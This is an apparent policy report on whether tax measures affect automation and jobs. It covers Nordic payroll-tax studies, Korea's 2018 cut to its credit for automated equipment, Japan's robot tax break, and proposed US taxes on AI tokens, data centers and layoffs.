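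Finland's payroll tax gives a more direct test of whether firms replace workers with machines when labor costs more. An employer's rate used to depend on how much depreciation it claimed, so otherwise similar firms paid different rates. The economists Youssef Benzarti and Jarkko Harju found in 2021 that firms with a higher rate employed fewer people but did not buy more machines to replace them. However, buying machinery could push a firm into a higher rate, which discouraged investment, so the study may understate how much firms would automate under an ordinary payroll tax.

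In the late 2000s, Sweden made labor cheaper instead, by cutting the employer payroll tax for workers under 26 from about 31% of pay to about 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that employment of young people rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Firms with many young employees increased both their workforce and their capital. If these firms had simply been choosing between people and machines, they would have bought fewer machines once people became cheaper.

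In both countries, the change in scale outweighed any substitution between workers and machines. This supports cutting payroll taxes to create jobs, but it is little evidence that payroll taxes are a major cause of automation. Neither study involved software that could do a whole office job, which the insurer is now deciding whether to use.

### Jobs outside the firm

Comparing firms can make a transfer of jobs look like a gain. Two rival manufacturers might start with 100 workers each. One wins a grant, takes orders from the other and grows to 105 workers, while the other shrinks to 95. The winner now has 10.5% more workers than its rival, but the two firms still employ 200 people in total. Hirvonen and colleagues found little sign that such transfers drove their results, though they could not follow every competitor.

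The American factory study is less exposed to this problem within an industry, because rivals mostly get the same tax treatment. Employment also rose in data covering whole industries in each state, including plants that opened or closed. But an industry with a bigger tax break could still draw workers and customers from the comparison industries. Curtis and colleagues note that other researchers have found that robots can reduce a region's employment even when the firms that adopt them grow, because those firms take business from rivals that use more labor.

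Investment in machinery can also create jobs at a firm's suppliers, which studies of the firm alone miss. In slides for a 2026 conference, Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen followed Belgian firms that made unusually large investments in machinery between 2003 and 2021. The firms hired more people without changing their mix of skills, as in Finland. But they also bought more work from outside suppliers, such as the specialists who install and program robots, and those suppliers employ many people with science and engineering degrees. The researchers estimate that new machinery raised demand for such graduates by about 20 percentage points more than demand for less educated, non-technical workers, entirely through suppliers. Smaller firms relied on outside skills more than larger ones did. The firms chose when to invest, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the tax studies, but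 it suggests that the factory and grant studies overstate how evenly machinery benefits workers with different skills.

The studies also count jobs without tracking individual workers. If a small business lays off a bookkeeper and hires an engineer, its head count stays the same, even though the bookkeeper may be unemployed for a year. Three of the economists behind the factory study have a grant to link workers' records to their employers' investments, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Does Capital Investment Affect Workers*.

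### From machinery to AI

There appears to be no direct evidence that a tax incentive changed firms' use of AI. The closest study, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues, 2025), examines a Swedish program that subsidized AI adoption in small and mid-sized firms. It compares firms that received the subsidy with unsuccessful applicants, giving more weight to those whose earlier trends were most similar to the recipients'.

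The subsidized firms posted more job advertisements over the next five years, mainly for AI specialists and other white-collar staff, but their employment did not change detectably. Hellsten and colleagues think that hiring took time and that firms first had to make other investments. The firms could also have been replacing people who left, or the advertisements could have gone unanswered. The 2025 paper follows firms for five years, so the grants must predate ChatGPT, and the AI involved was mostly not the kind that drafts letters or settles claims.

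Tax rules also affect the firms that develop software. *The "Windfall" Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*, Michel's defense of expensing, cites a 2024 study by Cowx, Lester and Nessa, which found that firms affected by the loss of immediate deductions for research in 2022 cut both research spending and jobs. Much of a software company's research spending goes to developers' pay, so a tax break for creating software partly subsidizes their employment. It may affect employment differently at the firms that later buy the software.

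Generative AI is more like the computers in the small-business study than the cutting machines in the Finnish one, which would suggest that tax breaks for AI would change the kinds of jobs more than the number. But the skilled workers who gained in the small-business study did work that computers of the time could not do, such as judging, planning and writing. AI models can now do part of that work, so even the group that gained in the 2000s might not gain from the next round of tax breaks.

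## What happened when South Korea and Japan changed tax breaks for robots

The tax breaks in the last section covered almost every kind of equipment, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a government changes the price of automation in particular. Tax changes in South Korea and Japan are a closer test. In 2018 South Korea cut a tax credit for automated equipment. Robot installations fell sharply, but average employment at the affected firms did not change detectably. In 2014 Japan gave its larger firms a new tax break for advanced machinery, and manufacturers that qualified bought more robots and employed slightly more people. In both countries the response looks too large for the size of the tax change, so something else probably explains part of it.

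### The Korean reform

From 2002, Korean firms could subtract part of the cost of automated equipment from their tax bill, on top of the usual deductions for depreciation. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) lists qualifying items that include, besides robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses, chip-making equipment and software for handling orders and sales. For fiscal years after 2017, the government cut the credit's rate for all but small firms.

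| Size of firm | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium-sized | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

A firm must be independent to count as small, so the tax break also fell by two percentage points for modest-sized companies owned by large groups.

The tax credit fell by two percentage points, which for large firms meant losing two-thirds of it. Some accounts get this wrong. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes robot taxes, reports that the rate for large firms fell from 7% to 3%, but 7% is the rate for small firms and 3% is the new rate for medium-sized firms. Robotics and Automation News (2017) described the change as a 2% increase in the tax liability on robots.

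The "robot tax" label dates from August 2017, six months after Bill Gates revived the idea. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported the planned cut to the tax break for the Korea Times, and other outlets soon called South Korea the first country with such a tax. According to WARC, a marketing information service, an industry source told the newspaper that the change was "not about a direct tax on robots" but could be seen as a similar policy. The comparison is fair in economic terms, since losing a subsidy raises the cost of a robot just as a tax would. But Korean firms paid no tax on robots, and even large firms still received a small subsidy for them.

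Slowing automation was not the government's aim either. Slides from CFE (2022), a Korean free-market think tank, call the label a misunderstanding because the cut was part of a general overhaul of tax breaks. Braun similarly writes that the government that took office in May 2017, after the president's impeachment, rolled back tax reductions for large companies to reduce inequality and help smaller firms compete.

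The government did not use firms' robot plans to decide which ones to affect, so researchers can treat the reform as a natural experiment. But the government also cut large firms' research credits and the credit for safety equipment at about the same time, so comparing large and small firms measures the combined effect of all these changes.

### Fewer robots

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of the reform. Its latest version is a chapter of Braun's dissertation. Because there are no data on which Korean firms bought robots, the researchers compared the number of new robots in each Korean industry with the number in the same Japanese industry from 2014 to 2021. After the reform, installations in Korea fell by 28% relative to Japan, or by 30% in the chapter's detailed results.

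The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 3% to one of about 50%. A second statistical method gives a fall that could be due to chance. Within Korea, industries with more affected firms cut their installations more, which is consistent with the estimated fall.

Holtmann and colleagues also compared affected firms with similar small ones. They had no figures for robots at this level, so they used all investment in fixed assets, including software. Relative to the small firms, affected firms' investment fell by 2.8% of their total assets. The whole drop was in machinery and other physical assets, with no detectable change in investment in intangible assets such as software.

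### Whether a two-point cut could do this

Braun works out what the credit is worth on a $100,000 machine, assuming a 24% profit tax, a 5% interest rate and a ten-year life.

| Tax treatment | Present value of tax savings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deductions over ten years | $19,459 |
| 40% of the cost deducted at once, the rest over ten years | $21,275 |
| Ordinary deductions and a 3% credit | $22,459 |
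| Ordinary deductions and a 5% credit | $24,459 |

For a medium-sized firm, the reform therefore lowered the tax savings from $24,459 to $22,459. This raised the machine's after-tax cost by 2.6%, from $75,541 to $77,541. If that alone reduced installations by 28%, each 1% increase in cost cut installations by more than 10%. If installations fell by only 3%, the low end of the margin of error, each 1% increase in cost would have cut them by about 1%.

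Other tax changes have produced surprisingly large responses. Braun cites a study in which ending a 40% bonus depreciation reduced investment by 17% to 20%. On the machine above, that tax break is worth $1,816, slightly less than Korean firms lost. Firms that struggle to borrow may invest less when they lose the cash, as Curtis and colleagues suggested for American factories. Korean firms may also have taken the cut as a sign that the new government would be less friendly to investment in general.

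The figures for individual firms are harder to believe. Investment averaged about 6% of assets across the sample, so a fall of 2.8 percentage points is almost half. Yet only about a quarter of large firms claimed the credit, according to tax records that Braun cites. If the same share of all affected firms claimed it and only they reacted, their investment would have had to fall by about 11 points, nearly twice the average rate. The credit cut cannot plausibly explain the whole fall, so the loss of other tax breaks or weaker business at larger firms probably contributed.

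The timing is another reason for doubt. Firms knew in August 2017 that the credit would shrink in 2018, which gave them a reason to buy robots early, yet Braun dates the start of a marked decline in Korean installations to 2017.

The electronics industry, one of the main users of robots in Korea, may account for some of the decline. Comparing Korean electronics firms with Japanese ones removes swings that affect both countries equally. But Korea depends more on memory chips, a market that slumped in 2019, so its firms may have had less reason to expand than Japan's. Japanese installations also vary a lot from year to year, which makes any comparison with them noisy.

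South Korea's minimum wage rose by 16.4% in 2018, according to Yoon's (2018) *최저임금과 자동화* (Minimum Wage and Automation), which studies whether such increases lead firms to replace low-skilled workers. Higher labor costs make robots more attractive, so the increase cannot explain why firms installed fewer of them, but it could distort comparisons of employment.

### Jobs at Korean firms

According to the 2025 abstract, affected firms increased employment, "consistent with the notion that robots replaced workers". In the more cautious 2026 text, employment at affected firms rose by an average of 2% relative to small firms, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 5%, so the study did not detect an average effect.

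Holtmann and colleagues then split the firms by size and age, because large, old companies usually find it easier to borrow.

| Change relative to small firms | Firms with easy access to finance | Firms short of finance |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of assets | No detectable change | −5.5 points |
| Employment | About +4% | No detectable change |
| Total spending on staff | No detectable change | No detectable change |
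| Sales | About +6% | No detectable change |

They think firms with money replaced some planned robots with other equipment and with workers, probably low-paid ones, since total wages did not rise as clearly as employment. Firms short of money invested less.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The employment estimate for firms short of finance is also positive, at about 2%, and the gap between the two groups is well within the margin of error. Firms that had replaced robots with people should also need more workers per unit of sales. But at the better-financed firms, sales grew at least as much as employment, which looks more like ordinary growth than a return to manual work.

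Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024). They used the sales thresholds that decide whether a firm counts as small, whereas many firms in the other study lost the credit because they belonged to a group. Among firms with sales of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $45 million to $180 million), they found that employment rose by about 3.8% and earnings per worker fell.

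The results are more credible because two different comparisons give similar answers. But the minimum wage increase could produce the same pattern. If the smaller firms had more low-paid staff, the increase would have raised their average pay and discouraged them from hiring. Larger firms would then seem, by comparison, to gain workers and have lower average pay, even if nothing had changed for them. This risk is smaller in Kang, Lee and Quach's comparison if the firms on either side of the threshold were alike.

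### The Japanese tax break

Japan instead expanded its tax breaks for new machinery. Small and medium-sized firms had received them since 1998, and in January 2014 the government extended similar ones to larger firms as part of the growth program known as Abenomics. Until March 2016, a firm could deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment at once or take a 5% credit. For another year, it could deduct half the cost at once or take a 4% credit. The tax break for larger firms then ended, while smaller firms kept theirs. The equipment had to be the latest model and raise productivity by at least 1% on average.

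Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, asked 13,000 manufacturers to list the robots in their asset registers, and 1,681 answered. The survey recorded each firm's robot purchases, which the Korean study lacked. To check whether the firms that answered were unusual, the researchers sent reminders to a random half of those yet to reply. Answers from this half showed no clear difference in the number of robots.

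They then compared firms as the rules changed for some firm sizes but not others. Moving from no special deduction to a full deduction raised the chance that a firm bought robots in a given year by about 2.5 percentage points. It also raised employment by about 2% and sales by about 5%.

Robots can hardly account for all of that growth. To raise average employment by 2% on their own, the extra 2.5% of firms that bought robots would have had to more than double their workforces. The tax break also covered other machinery and software, which may have helped firms grow without robots. Larger firms may also have done better in those years for unrelated reasons, such as a weak yen that helped exporters.

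In a separate analysis, Adachi and colleagues followed firms before and after their first robot purchase. Employment rose one to three years afterward, and they found no evidence that the number of production workers fell. In interviews, firms said they planned to move workers from tasks done by robots to other work. However, this analysis does not use the tax change, and companies that expect more orders are more likely to buy robots, so expected growth could explain the rise in employment.

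In a longer-run study, the same economists found that falling robot prices between 1978 and 2017 raised both the number of robots and employment in Japan (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024, *Robots and Employment*). This supports the idea that robots can add jobs. In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, they suggest that robots kept workers from leaving for other regions as the population shrank. Hours per worker fell, so part of the gain in jobs came from sharing work among more people.

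The end of Japan's tax break in March 2017 also affects the Korean estimate. Larger Japanese firms lost their support less than a year before Korean firms lost part of theirs. If Japan's tax break had encouraged robot purchases, ending it should have reduced Japanese installations, and Korea's fall would then look smaller than it was when compared with Japan.

### How both results can be true

Korean firms with easy access to finance hired more when robots became more expensive, while Japanese firms hired more when robots became cheaper. The average results for the two countries are closer than this contrast suggests. Under Braun's assumptions, a full deduction is worth about $4,500 on a $100,000 machine, and the cut to Korea's tax break was worth $2,000. If the Japanese response applied to Korea, the cut would have reduced employment by about 1%, which is just inside the margin of error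 of the Korean average.

The Korean and Japanese results truly conflict only for firms with easy access to finance, possibly because Korea already had more robots. In 2021, Korea had about 1,000 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, while Japan had 399. Korean firms may have already automated the tasks where robots save a lot, so the credit mainly paid for so-so automation. Going without the last few robots would then barely raise their costs, and people could do the work instead. In Japan, a new robot may still have cut costs enough for firms to win more customers and create work elsewhere in the factory.

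Holtmann and colleagues support the first part of this explanation. Sales and profits rose after the reform at firms with easy access to finance. The researchers take this as a sign that the credit had encouraged too much investment in automation, but they could not trace the gains to investment, since total investment at these firms hardly changed. A Bank of Korea study also suggests that robots displace workers in South Korea. Employment growth was about 2% lower at firms that introduced robots, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. But firms choose when to automate, so those that did may already have planned to shrink.

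These findings don't carry over easily to firms that rent their AI, because a tax credit for buying equipment would probably not apply to a subscription.

### Korean policy since 2018

Korea later merged its separate investment credits into one. *Does tax simplification enhance utilization and equity?*, a study of Korean tax data, dates the merger to 2018, which would make the effect of the robot credit hard to isolate. But Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) still lists separate credits for safety equipment, worker welfare and new technology, so the merger probably came later.

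Korea also pays firms to hire. A company that adds full-time staff can claim between 4 million and 15.5 million won (roughly $3,000 to $11,000) for each one, depending on its size and location, according to KPMG's *2025 Tax Reform* (2025). It can claim for up to three years in a row. For a firm choosing between a robot and a new worker, this can matter much more than losing $2,000 of credit on a $100,000 machine. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the 2018 cut may also have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, which makes sense because it raised revenue rather than spending it.

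South Korea has shifted its support for equipment toward industries that the government considers strategic. Samil PwC (2026) reports plans to widen the credits for strategic technologies such as semiconductors and to add a credit for goods made in Korea.

AI has revived the argument about taxing machines. As opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, who became president in 2025, called for a charge on AI and robots to preserve people's purchasing power if they lost their jobs. The charge would raise money for those workers, whereas the 2018 cut to the tax break was meant to make taxes fairer between large and small firms. Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of ITIF replied that South Korea needs automation because its workforce is shrinking (*Don't tax the robot*, The Korea Times, 2025). They want an investment credit of 10% for firms of every size and 25% for strategic technologies.

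Hyundai Motor's plans for humanoid robots, which its union has resisted, have made the dispute more concrete. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) argues that slower adoption does not protect Korean jobs in the long run, because companies can invest in countries where productivity rises faster. The 2018 reform fits the claim that less generous tax treatment reduces investment. Studies of the reform found no fall in employment, but they cover only the first few years, which is too short to show whether factories would eventually move abroad.

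## Proposed taxes on robots, AI tokens and layoffs

No country appears to have enacted a tax on robots or on AI tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes or produces. South Korea's 2018 cut to its tax credit for automated equipment comes closest. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several taxes on AI companies and data centers. Most would raise money for workers or communities but do little to discourage companies from replacing workers. A tax office can measure tokens, sales and electricity use, but it can't tell from them whether AI took over someone's work.

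### The range of proposals

Ramzanali groups the 34 options by what they would tax. Ten fall on data centers, two on computer chips, three on data, and ten on AI companies and their products. Five more are general reforms, such as higher corporate taxes. Only four fall directly on employers that automate: a robot tax, equal taxes on labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers.

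Governments already have versions of a few of these taxes, though none was a response to automation. France began taxing the revenue of large digital platforms in 2019, and Britain followed in 2020. Chicago's tax on software used over the internet was 11% in 2025 and probably covers AI subscriptions. American employers pay a mild layoff tax, because their unemployment insurance rate depends partly on how many former employees have claimed benefits.

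*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) and *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describe most of the 2026 federal proposals. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) covers another, and Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* gives the terms of the Sanders bill. The table's last column shows what each proposal would mean for an insurer choosing between a claims handler and software.

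| Proposal | What it would tax or subsidize | Who would pay | Effect on the insurer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | AI sales or the value of tokens | AI companies, and some firms that run open-weight models | Software costs up to 3% more at first |
| Wyden | Data centers' gross receipts, along with an end to their tax breaks | Data center operators | Software costs slightly more |
| Salinas | Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity | Software costs slightly more |
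| Sanders | Half of a company's stock, once | Companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI | Little or none |
| Kelly | Large technology companies, to pay for worker programs | Those companies | Little, if the tax falls on profits |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | A credit for 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year | The government | Training handlers costs less |

Salinas expects the electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data center uses electricity whether its servers settle claims, help handlers find a policy clause or stream films, so the tax does not distinguish between uses that replace workers and uses that help them. The training credit comes closest to rewarding firms that help workers, but an insurer could claim it for the two handlers it trains to supervise the software and still lay off the other 48.

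### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the token-tax bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, on August 6, 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). Ro Khanna joined as a sponsor two weeks later. The House has not voted on the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses. According to a summary on a legislation-tracking site, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would calculate two amounts every year and pay the larger:

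- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models processed
- 3% of what customers paid for its AI services, plus the value of certain deals with related companies

These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and they rise when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none.

Casar explained the two calculations in a New York Times interview, reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). Taxing the larger amount is meant to keep companies from avoiding the tax by changing what they call a token. In practice, the "token tax" would mostly work as a 3% sales tax on AI, because when a company sells its tokens at market value, 3% of its revenue is always more than 2% of their value. The token calculation gives the larger amount only when tokens are worth more than one and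 a half times what customers pay, as with a free chatbot funded by advertising.

A 3% tax on the insurer's $52,000 software adds $1,560 if the provider passes on the full amount. The software then costs $53,560, still $265 less than the handler. A rate just above 3.5% would make the handler cheaper. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar says in its announcement *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies get for automating a job. At the starting rate of 3%, it offsets about two-fifths of the $3,825 in payroll tax that the insurer saves.

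One provision does distinguish replacing workers from helping them. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone can run it on their own computers and there may be no sale to tax. In that case, the company running the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. An insurer that used an open-weight model to settle claims would owe the tax, while one that used it only to train claims handlers would not. Both would face the higher price if they bought their AI from a commercial provider instead.

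All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person, not AI, would have to do the main duties.

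A 3% tax would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of taxable AI sales, enough for 40,000 jobs at $75,000 each. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said in the announcement that it would raise little if Silicon Valley turned out to be wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that existing taxes would bring in up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue by 2030 in a rapid-growth scenario. A 3% tax would need $7.2 trillion of AI sales to match that.

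Casar prefers this tax to a higher tax on profits partly because AI companies may not be profitable when the layoffs come. In an op-ed for The American Prospect, he also called for taxing big corporations' use of AI at a higher rate than individuals' use. The bill's rates depend on unemployment instead, which is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. U-4 rose above 10% after the 2008 financial crisis for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also stay below 5% while firms hired far fewer young people, which is the main change in the American payroll data so far.

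### One rate for a chatbot and a tutor

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a simpler tax of 10% on token charges, with the money set aside for displaced workers. Suppose an insurer pays $5 per million tokens and has three possible uses for AI. A chatbot could answer 10,000 calls a year in place of a call-center worker who costs $53,825. An AI tutor could let a new worker practice on simulated customers, saving experienced colleagues about 20 hours of training time. A search of 10,000 old claims could show which customers' pipes are likely to burst. The table leaves out setup costs.

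| Use | Tokens a year | Token cost | Tax | Value to the insurer | Gain before tax | Gain after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that replaces a worker | 1 billion | $5,000 | $500 | $53,825 | $48,825 | $48,325 |
| Tutor that trains a worker | 100 million | $500 | $50 | $540 | $40 | −$10 |
| Search of old claims | 1 billion | $5,000 | $500 | $7,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Under the tax, the insurer keeps the chatbot and drops the tutor. The tax would have to reach about 980% for the insurer to keep the call-center worker, and at that rate the insurer would also drop the search, which replaces nobody.

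The result depends on how much each use saves. If the chatbot cost $52,000 a year, the 10% tax would raise that to $57,200 and the worker would keep the job. A flat token tax therefore discourages uses that barely pay for themselves, whether they replace workers or help them. These include the so-so automation that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo wanted to discourage, but also training tools with small or uncertain benefits.

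The tax takes ten times as much from the chatbot as from the tutor, because doing a whole job usually uses more tokens than helping someone do it. This is the best argument that a token tax tends to protect jobs. But the argument has limits, because the search for old pipes uses as many tokens as the chatbot to do work that nobody did before.

### Metering and auditing tokens

AI providers already count tokens to bill their customers, which makes the tax easier to collect than one on "automation". Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, would add a percentage to the provider's token charges and use the companies that run the computers to check the numbers. Providers have a reason to misreport, because customers see a model's answer but not how many tokens it took to produce. Their audit has three stages:

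1. The cloud company checks the provider's token count from outside, without access to the model's inner workings.
2. If that fails, the tax is a standard amount based on average token use.
3. If that fails too, auditors examine the model itself.

Irwin and colleagues rate a token tax as easy to audit and a low risk to innovation, and a levy on automation as hard to audit. These ratings are their own judgments. The token tax audit works best when the cloud company is independent of the AI provider, but Google, for example, runs its own models on its own servers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that fills both roles, but it would then be checking itself. They leave models that firms run on their own computers to further research.

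They also recommend taxing only final consumers and exempting AI that one business sells to another. Similarly, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want AI taxes to distinguish services for final users from productive investment. Exempting business purchases follows the standard advice against taxing what firms use in production. But the exemption would cover the insurer's claims software and nearly all the AI that employers use to replace workers, so a token tax that includes it can't discourage firms from replacing people.

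Casar chooses the second aim. When asked whether the tax would make businesses less efficient, he said the country should remove incentives to automate jobs and give workers time to adjust.

### Falling prices and redefined tokens

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token instead of a percentage. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes four objections from Dave Friedman's reply to Cuban. A token is an accounting unit that does not measure work or value. Providers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without changing the service. Prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. Finally, a tax on American providers would help foreign ones.

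Falling token prices alone would make a fixed charge unworkable. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 20% of a $5 price, but if the price fell 200-fold to 2.5 cents, the same tax would be 4,000%. A provider could also halve its tax bill by redefining tokens to fit twice as much text into each one.

A percentage tax avoids both problems. If tokens become twice as large and sell for twice as much, a 10% tax brings in the same amount. The Casar bill uses percentages for both of its calculations, so Friedman's first three objections matter much less for it than for Cuban's plan. Revenue could still fall if prices fell, unless customers bought enough extra tokens to make up the difference.

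The objection about foreign providers depends on where the government collects the tax. If it taxes only companies based in the country, a local insurer can avoid the tax by switching to a foreign model. Irwin and colleagues would instead tax tokens where customers use them, and they argue that countries without large AI companies would then get a share of the revenue. In Wossnig's simulations, which focus on a country that imports AI, taxes on computing or tokens largely miss the profits of foreign owners, but a tax on the foreign company's local sales, or one withheld from payments going abroad, reaches them. Irwin and colleagues' tax applies at the point of sale, so it is closer to a tax on local sales than to one on local computers.

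### Gates's exemption for beneficial uses

Bill Gates again proposed a robot tax in an August 2026 essay and extended it to AI tokens, according to Pringle (2026) in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. Like Casar, he argued that the tax system favors machines over workers. He said a tax would slow the replacement of workers a little and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He answered critics who call this inefficient by saying that innovation will make society rich enough to "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed."

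Two economists argued against the idea when Gates first raised it in 2017. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that where robots complement workers, a tax would reduce hiring and slow wage growth. The studies of American and Finnish factories support Seamans's argument for ordinary equipment but provide much less evidence about office software.

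Gates wants the tax to exempt purely beneficial uses of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper. That would be hard to write into law because education often gets cheaper by using less of teachers' time. One school could buy an AI tutor to give teachers more time for struggling students, while another could buy the same tutor to employ fewer teachers, and both purchases would qualify for the exemption.

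### Definitions and relabeling

In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" Katz and Zwick raised a harder problem in their comments on the 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. An automation tax requires officials to know which tasks an investment takes over, and Katz and Zwick doubted that officials could find out. The open-weight provision in the Casar bill has the same problem. If an insurer's staff costs fall after it installs a model, the model might have replaced claims handlers, customers might have left, or two handlers might have retired.

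Katz and Zwick also expected firms to relabel their assets, as they have done with buildings through cost segregation. American firms must deduct the cost of most commercial buildings over 39 years but can deduct equipment much faster, so building owners hire specialists to find parts, such as carpets and some wiring, that can count as equipment. If a specialist reclassifies $2 million of a $10 million office building, full expensing lets the owner deduct that $2 million at once instead of about $51,000 a year.

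AI would be easier to relabel than carpets. A supplier could split its $52,000 claims package into $2,000 of AI and $50,000 of ordinary software and support, which would cut the 3% tax from $1,560 to $60. The Casar bill's second calculation offers only a little protection. If the tokens were worth $5,000, the supplier would owe 2% of that, or $100. If the tax covered only AI that replaces workers, the insurer could also try to avoid it by calling the software "decision support" and having one handler approve its decisions.

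There are several ways around this problem, each with a tradeoff. A tax on all tokens requires no judgment about tasks but also applies to tools that help workers. Tying the tax rate to unemployment, as in the Casar bill, or to real wages, as Choi and Connell propose, avoids classifying individual assets but is much less precise. Other proposals would tax layoffs directly or reduce taxes on labor.

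### Charging for layoffs

A layoff tax would use information employers already report, because tax records show when a worker leaves the payroll. It would also directly tax one way of replacing workers, whatever technology the firm uses. For example, an insurer that gave its claims handlers a better search tool and kept them all would pay nothing.

The most obvious drawback of a layoff tax is that it would make hiring riskier. Suppose the tax is $15,750 per worker, the figure in an example from *The AI Layoff Trap*. If an insurer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of laying off a new claims handler, the tax adds $3,150 to the expected cost of hiring them, nearly as much as a year of employer payroll tax. Current employees would be better protected, but applicants would find fewer openings. The tax also would not apply to an insurer that stopped replacing handlers who left.

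A surcharge only on layoffs that AI causes would be narrower, but it would give employers a reason to blame weak sales instead. Congress is considering bills that would at least improve the data on AI-related layoffs. One, co-sponsored by Jacobs, would require large employers and federal agencies to report these layoffs to the Labor Department. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require better federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Employers who report honestly when no tax is involved may become less candid if their answers trigger one.

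### Equal taxes and cheaper labor

Governments can narrow the gap between taxes on labor and capital by raising one or lowering the other. Wyden's proposal and a bill from Senator Mark Warner would end full expensing for data centers, and ITEP wants depreciation rules that treat AI investment and labor roughly equally. In the earlier example of the insurer that rents its AI, ending expensing would add at most about $1,700 to the fee. The software would then cost $53,700, still $125 less than the handler. The Tax Foundation objects that the two data center proposals leave out investment abroad and could push construction overseas.

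Removing the employer's payroll tax would have a larger effect. The handler would then cost $50,000 and the software $52,000, so the insurer would keep the handler. Nobody would have to define a robot, count tokens or decide which tasks a program had taken over, because employers already have payroll records. Acemoglu proposed a similar policy in 2020 as a fallback in case an automation tax proved unworkable.

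Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, agrees that the employer's payroll tax is the main remaining tax difference between workers and machines when a firm chooses between them, but argues that workers bear nearly all of it. If so, a cut would eventually raise wages rather than protect the handler's job. Sweden's payroll tax cut raised young people's employment, which suggests that Michel's claim is too strong.

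Cost is a bigger obstacle. American wages total more than $10 trillion a year, so each percentage point cut from the payroll tax would cost over $100 billion a year. A 3% tax on AI would need more than $3.3 trillion in annual AI sales to cover that. Leddy quotes Patel and Gordon's warning that a specific AI tax "would likely do far less than its supporters hope." In their own article, they argue that taxing income from capital more like income from work would help the budget more. ITEP would start with capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets such as shares and often aren't taxed until the owner sells. Shareholders would then pay more tax on their gains from AI, whether or not the software had replaced anyone.

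## Whether policy can change which AI gets invented

The taxes in the last section mostly affect firms that are choosing among existing products. Policy could do more if it also changed which products developers build. Studies of car engines and factory machinery show that inventors respond to fuel prices and wages. But cheaper labor seems to discourage inventions that automate work but not to encourage other kinds. There is also little evidence that governments can reliably fund AI that helps workers. With general-purpose AI, the effect on workers also depends on how employers use it.

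### What attracts researchers to a technology

Directed technical change is the theory that prices, policy and market size influence which technologies get invented. The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that expensive labor leads inventors to look for ways to use less of it. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) sets out a modern version in which researchers choose between two technologies and work on whichever pays better.

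Suppose insurers settle some claims with handlers who use AI assistants, and others with automated systems that engineers run. A developer who could build either product can sell more copies of an assistant for 10,000 handlers than of a system for 1,000 engineers. This market-size effect favors research for the larger group. However, if engineers are scarce, the claims they can process are also scarce and command a higher price, so a tool that raises their output is worth more. This price effect favors research for the scarcer group. Research is also path dependent, because developers can reuse data, code and experience, which makes more research of the same kind cheaper.

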